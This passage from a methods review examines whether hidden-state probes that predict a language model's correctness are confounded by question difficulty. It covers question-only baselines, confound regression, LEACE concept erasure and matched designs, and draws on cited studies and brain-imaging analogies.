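A probe might rank problems well by difficulty just by detecting what kind they are. If geometry questions are harder than arithmetic ones, the topic alone gives a decent ranking. One way to rule this out is to test the probe on a kind of task missing from its training data.

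Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, ran such a test with 1,040 puzzles, 130 from each of eight planning tasks. One task, for example, is to name an action that can never become possible, however the puzzle unfolds. They first fitted several versions of item response theory to the results of models from three families. They preferred a version in which every puzzle has two difficulties:

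p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

The first difficulty, b₁, concerns questions about single steps, such as which actions are possible now and what they change. The second, b₂, concerns what can be reached over many steps. The formula multiplies the two probabilities, so a model cannot make up for weakness in one respect with strength in the other.

Huang and colleagues then trained linear probes on seven of the tasks to predict both difficulties, and tested them on the eighth. They repeated this until each task had been left out once. The table gives mean squared error, so lower is better.

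| Predictor | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Hidden states after removal of what surface features predict | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Surface features alone, such as the number of actions and the plan length | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Which task the puzzle belongs to | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Hidden states, trained on shuffled difficulties | 3.99 | 4.24 |

Knowing the task doesn't help when the task is new, so an error of 4.00 is roughly what a predictor achieves with no relevant information. Using hidden states reduced this error by 18% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger. Much of the larger model's advantage came from surface features, since removing their linear effect raised its error from 2.72 to 3.60.

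This result is modest evidence that models encode difficulty in a form that carries over to new tasks. Huang and colleagues chose the layer with the lowest error on the left-out tasks, which favours the probe. Puzzles from the same task also share much of their difficulty, so the test is closer to having eight independent cases than 1,040.

Difficulty is also hard to predict across tasks when the predictor doesn't use hidden states. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports predictions of difficulty from task features in 17 benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks and 0.23 on a benchmark left out entirely. Much of what a predictor learns about difficulty is therefore specific to the benchmarks it was trained on, and a correctness probe that relied on difficulty could do very well in one domain but fail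 in another.

### Counterparts to reaction time

A standard language model has no exact counterpart to reaction time, but several measures could stand in for it.

Output length is the obvious proxy for difficulty. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on AMC questions that students found harder, even when the model could solve them easily. Length also rose as the model's success rate fell, and the pattern became stronger at higher reasoning settings. In this respect, length resembles a person's reaction time, which can be long even on a question they get right. Controlling for length therefore removes a mixture of difficulty for people and difficulty for the model, perhaps more of the former.

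A probe that uses the last token of an answer can pick up length if the model encodes how far into the text that token is, so it is worth checking for length. Time on task affects fMRI differently, because the fMRI signal builds up over time, whereas each hidden state belongs to a single token.

Another possible measure of difficulty is the model's uncertainty, based on the probability it gave to each token it wrote. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found that in Qwen3-1.7B this probability averaged about 0.90 per token for correct answers and 0.86 for the others, with heavy overlap. The five most confident wrong answers averaged about 0.95. Token probability is therefore a poor measure of difficulty in this model. It is also closer to self-judgement than reaction time is, so controlling for it could remove part of what the researcher is looking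 for.

Looped language models, the kind that Kirin studied, are a closer parallel. They pass each token through the same layers repeatedly. If such a model can stop early on easy tokens, the number of passes measures the time it spent on each token.

### Question-only baselines

A question-only baseline is the most direct test of how far difficulty predicts correctness. The researcher trains it on the same labels as the probe, tests it on the same held-out questions and compares the two scores. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the hidden states contain information about the answer beyond what can be predicted from the question.

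Researchers have built such baselines in quite different ways. For mathematics problems, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) uses the benchmark's own difficulty level, the topic, five simple counts such as the number of characters and equations, and the name of the model. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) has a separate, more powerful language model rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 10, once for a typical language model and once for a college graduate. Other researchers train a classifier on the question text.

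A weak baseline makes a probe look good. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues predicted whether a model's single answer to a mathematics question would be right, and averaged the AUROC over three datasets. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe reached 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a prediction from the question's words and 0.61 for one from its length. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe reached only 0.68, while length alone reached 0.73. The strongest baseline can be hard to guess beforehand, so it is sensible to try several and compare the probe with the best one.

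Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, turned this comparison into a measure. They studied factual questions and predicted, before the model answered, whether its answer would be wrong. They assume that the hidden state s contains information about the question and information about the model, and they estimate the contribution of the second as

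model-side contribution ≈ A(φ(s)) − A(φ′(s′))

Here φ is a classifier trained on the hidden state, and A is its score, such as AUROC. Seo and colleagues call the last term the approximate question-side effect. They compute it by giving the question to sBERT, a much smaller language model, which turns it into a vector s′. A second classifier, φ′, learns to predict from s′ whether the large model will answer correctly. sBERT has only 22.7 million parameters, so it can encode what a question is about but few of the answers. Seo and colleagues therefore treat the score of φ′ as the part of the result that comes from the question alone.

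They describe several shortcuts that such a classifier can use. One is the subject of the question. If a model gets 90% of science questions right and 30% of history questions, a classifier that detects only the subject will reach an AUROC of 0.81, the same as the easy-or-hard probe in the 1,000-question example. Another is the type of question, since a model that guesses between two options will be right half the time, while a guess at an open question will nearly always be wrong. The classifier can also use faulty labels. If the only accepted answer to a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics", the model's other correct answers count as errors, and a classifier can learn which subjects have this problem.

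For Llama-3-8B, the question-side effect on six datasets ranged from 0.67 to 0.83, well above chance. Seo and colleagues then weakened the shortcuts by removing two-option questions or by taking the training and test questions from different domains. Their probe here was a small three-layer network.

| Dataset | Version | Question alone (AUROC) | Hidden states (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Original | 0.826 | 0.888 |
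| ParaRel | New domains in the test | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| HotpotQA | Original | 0.684 | 0.806 |
| HotpotQA | No two-option questions | 0.554 | 0.732 |
| Mintaka | Original | 0.667 | 0.771 |
| Mintaka | Both changes | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| Explain | Original | 0.694 | 0.847 |
| Explain | New domains in the test | 0.619 | 0.686 |

The most striking result is on ParaRel, where a tiny outside model comes within about 0.06 of the 0.888 score. The high score therefore may not show that the model detects gaps in its own knowledge. Both scores fall sharply on new test domains.

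Seo and colleagues also tried a predictor that used only the probabilities of the first answer token, after telling the model to answer in one word. It scored 0.69 on the original ParaRel, far below the probe, but 0.73 on the version with new domains, slightly above the probe. A few token probabilities can hold little information about the domain, so this predictor relied on it less than the probe did. Combining the probabilities with the hidden states gave 0.76, the best result on the version with new domains.

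The gap between the two scores can be misleading. Seo and colleagues note that it grew on most of the altered datasets, and they suggest that the probe then made more use of information about the model. But AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a baseline of 0.826 leaves at most 0.174 for anything else to contribute, while a baseline of 0.576 leaves 0.424. The gap could therefore grow even if the probe's use of the hidden states stayed the same. On Explain, which asks for longer answers, the gap shrank from about 0.15 to 0.07. Information about the question and information about the model may also overlap. If they do, the subtraction measures only what the hidden states add to the question, which can be much less than what they contain.

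### Correct answers and refusals

Kazei used stricter baselines to test for a different shortcut. Researchers often test whether a model can detect gaps in its knowledge by mixing easy questions about the past with questions about events after its training data ended. The model gets the old questions right and the new ones wrong, so a probe can predict correctness from whether a question mentions 2025.

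Kazei built ConfabQA to break this link. Of its 784 questions, 153 are about obscure older facts, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. These facts were probably in the training data, but small models often get them wrong. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the questions about well-known older facts, 33% of those about obscure older facts and 20% of those about recent events.

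Kazei compared each probe with the strongest of four baselines. One used the words of the question and another used simple numerical features of the text. A third added the domain, and the last also added the category (well-known, obscure or recent), which amounts to a rough difficulty rating. The results for Qwen3-1.7B, in percentage points of accuracy over the strongest baseline, were:

| What the probe predicts | Questions | Gain from hidden states |
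|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | All | +2.4 |
| Correct answer | Older facts only | +3.0 |
| Correct answer | Obscure older facts only | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | All without a correct answer | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | The same, recent events only | +9.6 |

The gains for correctness are no larger than the variation of 3 to 6 points between test folds. They also slightly favor the probe, because Kazei took its best result from 29 layers and the best baseline from only four. The gains for refusal are about four times the variation between folds.

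Refusals should be easier to detect than errors because the last hidden state before the answer has to lead to the answer's first word. Qwen's refusals nearly all begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and Kazei's probe turned out to detect that opening. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model may not compute it. Success at detecting refusals is therefore poor evidence that a probe can detect errors, even though many benchmarks count both as failures.

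Hidden states can add substantial information about correctness. Kazei also tested models on two established sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On PopQA, hidden states added 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B but 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Size does not explain the difference, since the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei left refusals out of the test. Llama's probe also kept about 81% of its margin over guessing the most common label when it was applied to another dataset without retraining.

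Kazei suggests that the cause may be a stage in Llama's later training that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Kazei found no equivalent stage in the published accounts of Qwen3. No one has yet tested this explanation by training the same model with and without such a stage, but it would account for why results from one model family don't carry over to another.

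### When the baseline contains facts about the model

One objection is that a question-only baseline can control for too much. Suppose a model is unusually bad at history. A text classifier trained on the model's results will learn to predict errors on history questions. That weakness is a fact about the model, so a hidden state that encoded it would contain a kind of self-knowledge. But anyone comparing a probe with this baseline would attribute the whole effect to the question.

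The objection is right that the classifier gets information about the model from its training labels, which record the model's successes and failures, even though it never sees the model's hidden states. This is true even of sBERT, which Seo and colleagues chose because it encodes so little knowledge, since it is trained on Llama's record. If a baseline predicts as well as a probe, self-knowledge isn't needed to explain the probe's score, though the hidden states may still contain some.

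Some probes use the hidden state from before the answer. The prompt completely determines that state, so in principle a copy of the model could compute it from the prompt alone. When such a probe beats a text classifier, it uses information that the classifier could not extract from the question, most likely because the classifier lacks the model's knowledge. The probe gives every attempt at a question the same score, so it cannot distinguish the attempts that succeed from those that fail.

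In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested what such a probe adds. They averaged the model's hidden state at the last token of each question, once over the questions it went on to answer correctly and once over those it answered incorrectly. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a question's score is its position along that direction. For comparison, they trained a classifier to predict the same labels from an OpenAI text embedding of the question.

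Both learned from TriviaQA, a broad set of trivia questions. The researchers then applied them unchanged to other subjects. Two of their six models show the pattern:

| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B: text classifier | Llama 3.1 8B: probe | Llama 3.3 70B: text classifier | Llama 3.3 70B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
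| Countries of cities | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Simple sums | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. On the birth years, cities, medals and sums, the probe did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. The text classifier had presumably learned which trivia topics each model was good at, which didn't help with sums. For one model, its AUROC on sums was 0.34, meaning it usually ranked sums the model got wrong above sums it got right. Neither method could predict success on GSM8K, where the model has to reason through several steps.

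Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a signal in the hidden states that transfers between factual subjects better than the text classifier's. They conclude that it reflects the model's own competence, but it could instead reflect how well known something is. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, the highest scores went to questions about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which are easy for almost any model. A direction that encoded fame would predict success on trivia, cities and birth years without encoding anything specific to the model.

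One could separate these explanations by comparing the probe with a baseline made from other models' success rates on the same questions. If the probe still predicted failures that the other models did not share, it would have found something specific to this model. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues made a similar comparison with students' results, and their probe predicted a model's failures better than those results did. However, language models may resemble one another more than they resemble students, so a baseline from other models could be harder to beat.

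What a baseline should include depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that the hidden state reflects which questions this model tends to get wrong, a baseline trained on the model's own record removes part of what the researcher is trying to measure, so a baseline built from difficulty for people or for other models is fairer. If the claim is that the hidden state shows whether the current attempt is going wrong, the baseline should include everything available before the attempt. Bulut points out that a probe on the hidden state before the answer would be a stronger baseline than text features, and it would be a fair one for this second claim.

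### Predicting other concepts from the text alone

Probes for other concepts need a similar control, a classifier trained to predict the concept's label from the text alone. In ConfabQA, for example, Kazei trained a probe to detect whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. The probe was right 98.2% of the time, while always guessing "after" would be right 62% of the time. But nearly every question about a recent event names a year, and classifiers given only the text were right 94% to 95% of the time. Kazei therefore treats the result as a check that the dataset works and draws no conclusion from it about the model's internal knowledge.

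A high text-only score weakens the claim that the probe has found an abstract concept beyond the words that usually accompany it. The model may still encode the concept. For example, a model that encodes the year in a question encodes something about time.

Probes for more abstract concepts can be confounded in the same way. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, trained probes to detect features of short stories about harm, such as whether a character acted intentionally or could have foreseen the outcome. They varied the wording, left explicit labels out of the stories, and tested each probe on a type of scenario missing from its training data. These precautions make it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising a familiar plot. But some stories involve chains of command, where characters' roles fix some features in advance, so a word like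 "soldier" might help to predict whether someone acted freely. A text classifier trained and tested on the same scenario types as each probe would measure how much such words contribute.

A classifier that uses wording but has no factual knowledge should score close to 0.5 at telling true from false sentences in matched pairs. A much higher score would mean that the wording helps predict which sentences are true, and the researcher could correct the dataset before training any probe.

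## Regressing difficulty out of the data

Confound regression, which language-model researchers usually call residualizing, tries to remove information about difficulty from the hidden states before the probe is trained. A question-only baseline measures how well difficulty predicts correct answers, but it leaves that information in the hidden states, where a probe can still use it. Snoek and colleagues call confound regression perhaps the most common control for confounds in brain decoding, and Todd and colleagues used it to remove reaction time from their data.

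### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has saved the hidden states for a few thousand answers and has a difficulty score D for each question. Each hidden state is a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. The method treats each number as a straight-line function of difficulty plus a remainder:

xⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼD + eⱼ

The probe may use only the remainder, eⱼ. The steps are as follows.

1. Divide the questions into folds and set one fold aside for testing. All answers to the same question go in the same fold.
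2. In the training folds only, find aⱼ and bⱼ for each number by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared error. The slope bⱼ is the covariance of xⱼ and D divided by the variance of D.
3. Subtract aⱼ + bⱼD from xⱼ for every answer in the training folds.
4. Make the same subtraction in the test fold, using the aⱼ and bⱼ from the training folds.
5. Train the probe on the corrected training data and score it on the corrected test data.
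6. Repeat until each fold has served as the test.

After step 3, none of the numbers in the training data correlates with D, and neither does any weighted sum of them. A linear probe computes such a sum, so its scores on the training data cannot rise or fall steadily with difficulty.

Giving the probe D as an extra input, while leaving the hidden states unchanged, does not control for difficulty. Researchers add confounds as inputs in ordinary regression, where they look at the estimated effect of each input separately. But a decoding study draws its conclusion from the overall accuracy, and Snoek and colleagues explain that an extra input that helps to predict the target will tend to raise it.

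### Gender and brain size

Snoek and colleagues tested confound regression and a rival method on brain scans from 122 women and 95 men. They used a decoder to predict gender from each scan, and the confound was brain size. Men's brains are about 15% larger on average, in line with their larger bodies, so a researcher interested in local differences in brain structure would want to exclude the effect of size.

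In this sample, brain size correlated with gender at 0.59 when they estimated it from grey matter and at 0.65 when they used white matter. They then ran their decoding pipeline with brain size as the only input. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 0.81 for grey matter and 0.78 for white matter, where chance is 0.5. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The same analysis approach*, recommend this kind of check, in which researchers apply their full analysis to the design variables and to control and simulated data.

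As an alternative to confound regression, Snoek and colleagues discarded people until brain size and gender no longer correlated significantly. They also tried confound regression in two forms, fitting the lines either to the whole dataset at once or, as in the steps above, separately within each set of training folds.

| Control | People used | Decoding of gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | Up to about 0.85 |
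| Discarding people | 117 (grey matter), 131 (white matter) | Often higher than with no control, especially for grey matter |
| Regression on the whole dataset | 217 | Below chance in all white-matter analyses and some grey-matter ones |
| Regression within folds | 217 | About 0.70 |

Only the last result is plausible. It suggests that local brain structure does carry information about gender, though less than brain size alone.

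Discarding people should have lowered the score, because the decoder lost a useful clue and much of its data (about 46% for grey matter and 40% for white matter). Snoek and colleagues found that the people they discarded were harder to classify than those they kept. They illustrated this with the most extreme of 1,000 simulated datasets, in which discarding cases raised accuracy from 0.59 to 0.80. The decoder misclassified 75% of the discarded cases and 20% of the others. The same pattern appeared in the real scans.

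A correctness probe could run into this problem too. Suppose a model answers correctly either because the question is easy or because the model strongly encodes the relevant fact. To balance difficulty, a researcher would discard many right answers to easy questions and many wrong answers to hard ones. Most of the remaining right answers would be to hard questions, which require a strong encoding, and many of the remaining wrong answers would be to easy questions, which the model would miss only if its encoding were very weak. A probe for the strength of the encoding would therefore do better on the remaining answers than on the full set.

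### Why regression can push a decoder below chance

The below-chance scores have a different cause. In the extreme case, all true statements are hard and all false ones are easy. If a hidden-state number is pure noise, regressing difficulty out of the whole dataset still gives the true and false statements exactly the same average, say 0. If the researcher then splits the data into equal halves and the true statements average +0.1 in the training half, they must average −0.1 in the test half. A probe that learns "higher means true" will therefore tend to be wrong on the test half.

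The effect is slight for a single feature, but a probe can combine thousands of these reversals. In simulations by Snoek and colleagues with 1,000 features of pure noise and a confound that matched the target perfectly, accuracy fell to 0%. Weaker confounds and fewer features produced smaller drops. When they fitted the regression within the training folds, accuracy stayed at chance throughout, because chance correlations in the training data no longer had to be offset by opposite ones in the test data.

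Probe studies often have thousands of features and only a few hundred questions, so this bias could easily hide a real signal. Snoek and colleagues suggest that it may help explain why Todd and colleagues, who fitted their regression to the whole dataset, could no longer decode task rules. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* also compared the two forms of regression on brain scans. Both removed linear confounding, but regression within folds gave scores closer to the decoder's performance on new data.

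### What regression removes along with difficulty

Even regression within folds removes part of the signal that the researcher wants to keep. Let T be the target (truth or correctness) and D be difficulty, both standardized to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose they correlate at 0.6. The best straight-line prediction of T from D is then 0.6D. If one hidden-state number encoded T perfectly and contained no other trace of difficulty, regression would turn it into

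T − 0.6D, which has a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

So 64% of the variance of the truth component survives. At a correlation of 0.3 it would be 91%, and at 0.9 only 19%.

A correlation of 0.6 is not extreme. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, where the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, difficulty and correctness correlate at −0.61, and the sign makes no difference to how much survives. Suppose a probe in that example detects correctness and nothing else. It gives right answers an average score of 1 and wrong answers an average score of 0, whether the question is easy or hard. The average score is then 0.9 for all answers to easy questions and 0.3 for all answers to hard ones. Regression removes this difference of 0.6, which amounts to lowering every score on an easy question by 0.6:

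| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Hard questions | 1 | 0 |

On average, a right answer to an easy question scored 1 point higher than a wrong answer to a hard one before the correction, and scores only 0.4 points higher after it. Such pairs make up about two thirds of all pairs of right and wrong answers. If the scores also contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the pooled AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.79. This probe never used difficulty, so a drop after regression doesn't prove that a probe relied on it. The within-question AUROC stays at 0.92, because the correction shifts all answers to a question by the same amount.

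Regressing out difficulty can remove the entire signal when difficulty is on the causal path to the error, as in the earlier example of a model that loses track in a long puzzle. If the model lost track in every puzzle with more than three steps and never in a shorter one, regressing out whether a puzzle has more than three steps would also remove any sign that the model had lost track.

### An unreliable measure of difficulty

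Regression can also remove too little, because it removes only what the measured difficulty score predicts. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects the thing it is supposed to measure. Suppose the researcher's score is M = D + n, where D is true difficulty with a variance of 1 and n is unrelated noise, also with a variance of 1. Half of the variance of M reflects true difficulty, so its reliability is 0.5. The best prediction of D from M is M/2, and subtracting it leaves

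D − M/2 = D/2 − n/2, which has a variance of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

Half the variance of difficulty therefore stays in the data. Suppose a number in the hidden state encodes only difficulty, which correlates with truth at 0.6. After the correction, the number still correlates with truth at 0.42. If true and false cases are equally common and the number is normally distributed within each class, a probe that uses it has an AUROC of 0.86 before the correction and 0.75 after.

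This probe detects only difficulty, yet its AUROC drops slightly less than that of the probe in the previous example, which detected only correctness. A researcher therefore can't tell from the size of the drop which kind of probe they have. An AUROC well above 0.5 after regression can distinguish the two only if the measure of difficulty is reliable.

A researcher can measure difficulty more reliably by having the model attempt each question more times. In the 1,000-question example, the success rate over a single attempt has a reliability of 0.38 as a measure of how likely the model is to get a question right. Five attempts raise the reliability to 0.75, and fifty raise it to 0.97. The attempt that the probe classifies must not count toward the success rate, because the difficulty score would then contain part of the label, and regressing out the score would remove that part.

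More attempts do not help if the score measures the wrong kind of difficulty. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) estimated the difficulty of 1,500 problems from the results of 32 language models and compared the estimates with existing labels. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the official ratings of programming problems, 0.42 with the levels assigned to mathematics problems, and 0.56 with the number of clauses in logic puzzles. If the linear correlations are similar, regressing out one of these labels would leave roughly 70% to 80% of the variance in difficulty for models.

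### Traces that a straight line misses

The procedure assumes that hidden states change linearly with difficulty. Suppose there are five equally common difficulty levels, and one hidden-state number is 1 for problems at the hardest level and 0 for all others. A linear fit to difficulty explains only half of this number's variance. The residual is still highest at the hardest level, so if the model fails mostly on those problems, even a linear probe can use the residual to predict errors.

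When difficulty comes in a few levels, researchers can simply treat each level as a separate category and subtract its average hidden state. For a continuous measure, Snoek and colleagues suggest replacing the linear model with a nonlinear one, as some brain-imaging studies have done.

These corrections equalize averages, but difficulty can also affect how widely the numbers vary. For example, harder questions can produce sparser hidden states, as the previous section described. A nonlinear probe could detect that difference even if every number had the same average for easy and hard questions.

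### When regression adds information

Regression can also make the confound easier for a nonlinear probe to detect. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and averages 0.52 on easy questions and 0.48 on hard ones, so it barely predicts difficulty. Regressing out difficulty subtracts these averages, which leaves values of −0.52 and 0.48 on easy questions and −0.48 and 0.52 on hard ones. A decision tree, which classifies items by a series of cut-offs, can then separate all the easy questions from the hard ones using this feature alone.

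Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) showed in *Confound-leakage* that this happens in practice, even when researchers fit the regression within training folds. In their most extreme test, they used the target itself as the confound, so a successful correction would leave nothing to learn. A small decision tree predicting which bank customers would take up a savings product reached an AUROC of 0.75 on the original data and 0.98 after the correction. The researchers then shuffled each feature so that it contained no information about the customers. The AUROC was 0.52 without the correction and again 0.98 with it, so the tree must have been using information that the correction had added.

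Their medical example is more worrying because it is easy to mistake for a success. The task was to predict from 6,016 speech features whether a person had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.71. Hamdan and colleagues then regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score, and the AUROC rose to 0.86. When they regressed out only the depression score, it was 0.91, and even shuffled speech features gave 0.84. Depression correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61, about as strongly as difficulty correlates with correctness in the 1,000-question example.

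The numbers in a hidden state usually take many more than two values, so the simplest form of this leak is less likely there. But Hamdan and colleagues also found leaks with skewed continuous features, and the risk grew with the number of features. They think linear models are probably safe, so the problem matters mainly for probes that are small neural networks, like the three-layer one Seo and colleagues used.

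If a score rises after regression, the confound may have been masking a real signal, or the regression may have caused a leak. To test for a leak, a researcher can shuffle the features, repeat the regression and check whether the score falls to chance. Hamdan and colleagues also recommend trying to predict the target from the part of each feature that the regression subtracts. If that part predicts the target better than the original features do, there is probably a leak. They know of no test that can rule out a leak.

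Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions*, train the classifier on the unadjusted features and then divide its performance into a part that the confounds can explain and a part that they cannot. For a correctness probe, one could predict correctness from measured difficulty alone, then from difficulty and the probe's score together, and report the improvement. The prediction from difficulty can be nonlinear. An unreliable measure of difficulty would still make the probe look better than it is.

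### Erasing difficulty with LEACE

Confound regression needs a difficulty score for every item, including those in the test set. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) needs the scores only to work out which direction to remove from the hidden states. A researcher can then remove that direction from any new hidden state without a difficulty score.

*LEACE* (2023) starts from a precise goal called linear guardedness. The data guard a concept if no linear classifier can predict it better than a classifier that ignores the data and always gives the same output. *LEACE* proves that, for a concept with distinct categories such as "easy" and "hard", this holds exactly when every category has the same average hidden state. It is also equivalent to a covariance of zero between every number in the hidden state and the concept. The formula is

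r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where h is the hidden state and μ is the average hidden state. The matrix W "whitens" the data, meaning that it rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the direction in which the whitened data covary with difficulty, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts this component from h. Of all the linear edits that achieve guardedness, it changes the hidden states least on average. If the editor may also use the difficulty of each item, the smallest edit is ordinary confound regression.

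LEACE and confound regression can have quite different effects. Suppose the hidden states encode correctness but do not separately encode difficulty. Then only the correctness direction covaries with difficulty, so LEACE deletes it and leaves the probe no information about correctness. If correctness and difficulty had a correlation of 0.6, confound regression would leave 64% of the variance along that direction.

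*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit. When two labels are associated, no edit can equalize the averages both across the whole dataset and within each class unless it also removes all the linear signal for the target. In the table of corrected scores above, for example, easy and hard questions now have the same average overall, but among right answers, those to hard questions score 0.6 higher. The correction has made difficulty detectable within each class, where it could not be detected from the original scores.

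He, Li and colleagues tested this with image models, on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces and on chest X-rays. In the X-rays, the target was a collapsed lung and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

They propose a variant that equalizes the averages only within each class. For a correctness probe, it would give easy and hard questions the same average hidden state among right answers, and separately among wrong answers. This would leave a pure correctness signal untouched, since its averages within each class are already equal, but would remove a pure difficulty signal. On the X-rays, the variant recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and the tube was not much easier to detect than under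 LEACE. The variant looks like a better fit for correctness probes than standard LEACE, but this has not been tested on language models. Fitting it requires the correctness labels, so a researcher must fit it on the training data alone.

Both versions share some of the weaknesses of confound regression. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept, and the guarantee covers only the data used for fitting. As He, Li and colleagues point out, a linear probe's failure to find the concept in those data is not evidence that the erasure worked, because the method guarantees that failure. Testing whether the erasure worked therefore requires new data.

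A correction can also go wrong on new data if the link between difficulty and correctness changes. If it was fitted where hard questions mostly get wrong answers, it will be too strong on a test set where they get right answers as often as wrong ones. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware confounding adjustment versus linear residualization*, found that an adjustment based on the assumed causes of the data was more stable than ordinary regression when such links changed, and recommended it for linear models.

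### Removing prompt length from a correctness probe

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* is an example of confound regression done well but with an easy confound, the number of tokens in the prompt. The study used one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and 444 programming tasks, of which the model solved about 40% at the first attempt. It refitted the regression on the training part of each of 50 random splits of the tasks and used a linear probe. These choices avoid the below-chance bias and probably avoid leaks as well.

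The probe's AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and three nonlinear models that used only prompt length did no better. Prompt length has almost no measurement error, so the result is good evidence that the probe does not simply detect prompt length.

It is much weaker evidence about difficulty, because regressing on length removes only the part of difficulty that length predicts. The tasks were labeled easy, medium or hard, but the study did not control for these labels. A simple way to do so would have been to subtract the average hidden state for each level, though three broad levels would still miss much of the variation in difficulty.

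Another possible confound is the length of the program a task requires. The model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, so some attempts may have failed because the program was cut off. A hidden state that encoded the expected length of the program would help predict those failures, even if it contained no information about a mistake in the code.

### Removing output length from hidden-state paths

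Gjølbye and colleagues used regression for a different purpose, to find out whether reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, process hard problems differently or just for longer. Difficulty was the variable of interest, and output length was the confound.

They recorded a hidden state every ten tokens as a model worked on a problem, which traces a path through the space of hidden states. They calculated how direct the path was by dividing the distance between its ends by its total length. Long paths are less direct for purely mathematical reasons. If every step went in a random direction, the distance from the start would grow only with the square root of the number of steps, so directness would be about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400, even if nothing else changed.

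Gjølbye and colleagues regressed directness on the logarithm of output length, separately for each model and layer, then calculated the rank correlation between the residuals and difficulty. For six reasoning models on programming problems, the correction changed the median correlation from −0.73 to +0.41. Harder problems produced more direct paths for their length, although the paths had seemed more wandering before the correction. The corrected median for comparable models without reasoning training was −0.04. On mathematics problems, the corrected correlations were close to zero for both kinds of model, and on logic puzzles they were similar, at +0.26 and +0.24.

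The result depends partly on the form of the correction. Gjølbye and colleagues compared models' corrected correlations under four methods. Replacing the logarithm of length with one over the square root of length gave nearly the same ordering of the models, with an agreement of 0.96. Taking logarithms of both directness and length gave an unrelated ordering, and comparing outputs within bands of similar length gave a partly reversed one, with an agreement of −0.62. The gap between reasoning models and the others on programming problems persisted under all four methods, but its size varied. With a confound this strong, a single form of regression is not enough to establish the size of an effect.

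The study corrected summary statistics of the paths rather than the hidden states, so it does not show whether a probe would still work after length was removed from those states. Gjølbye and colleagues trained probes to predict difficulty from the end of the prompt, but did not correct for the prompt's length. Correctness is also still confounded with difficulty in their data, because models fail more often on harder problems. When they analysed right and wrong answers separately, the main pattern on programming problems remained in both groups but was weaker for wrong answers.

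## Matched designs and comparisons within one question

Unlike regression, a matched design doesn't require estimating how difficulty affects the data. The researcher compares only cases in which the confound has the same value in both classes, so a decoder or probe can't use it to tell the classes apart. Matching usually requires discarding data, which can bias the score, as it did when Snoek and colleagues excluded people to balance brain size.

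### Trials matched on reaction time

*Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth* (2013) applied this design to brain imaging. Twenty-eight people aged 8 to 18 saw three characters and pressed a key to report the digit that differed from the other two. On easy trials, such as "×2×", the digit was in the position that matched its key. On hard trials, such as "212", the correct answer (1) was in a position that didn't match its key, and the distracting 2s were also possible answers. People took an average of 970 milliseconds on hard trials and 687 on easy ones. The posterior medial frontal cortex, which, according to one theory, detects conflict between possible responses, was also more active on hard trials (t = 6.66).

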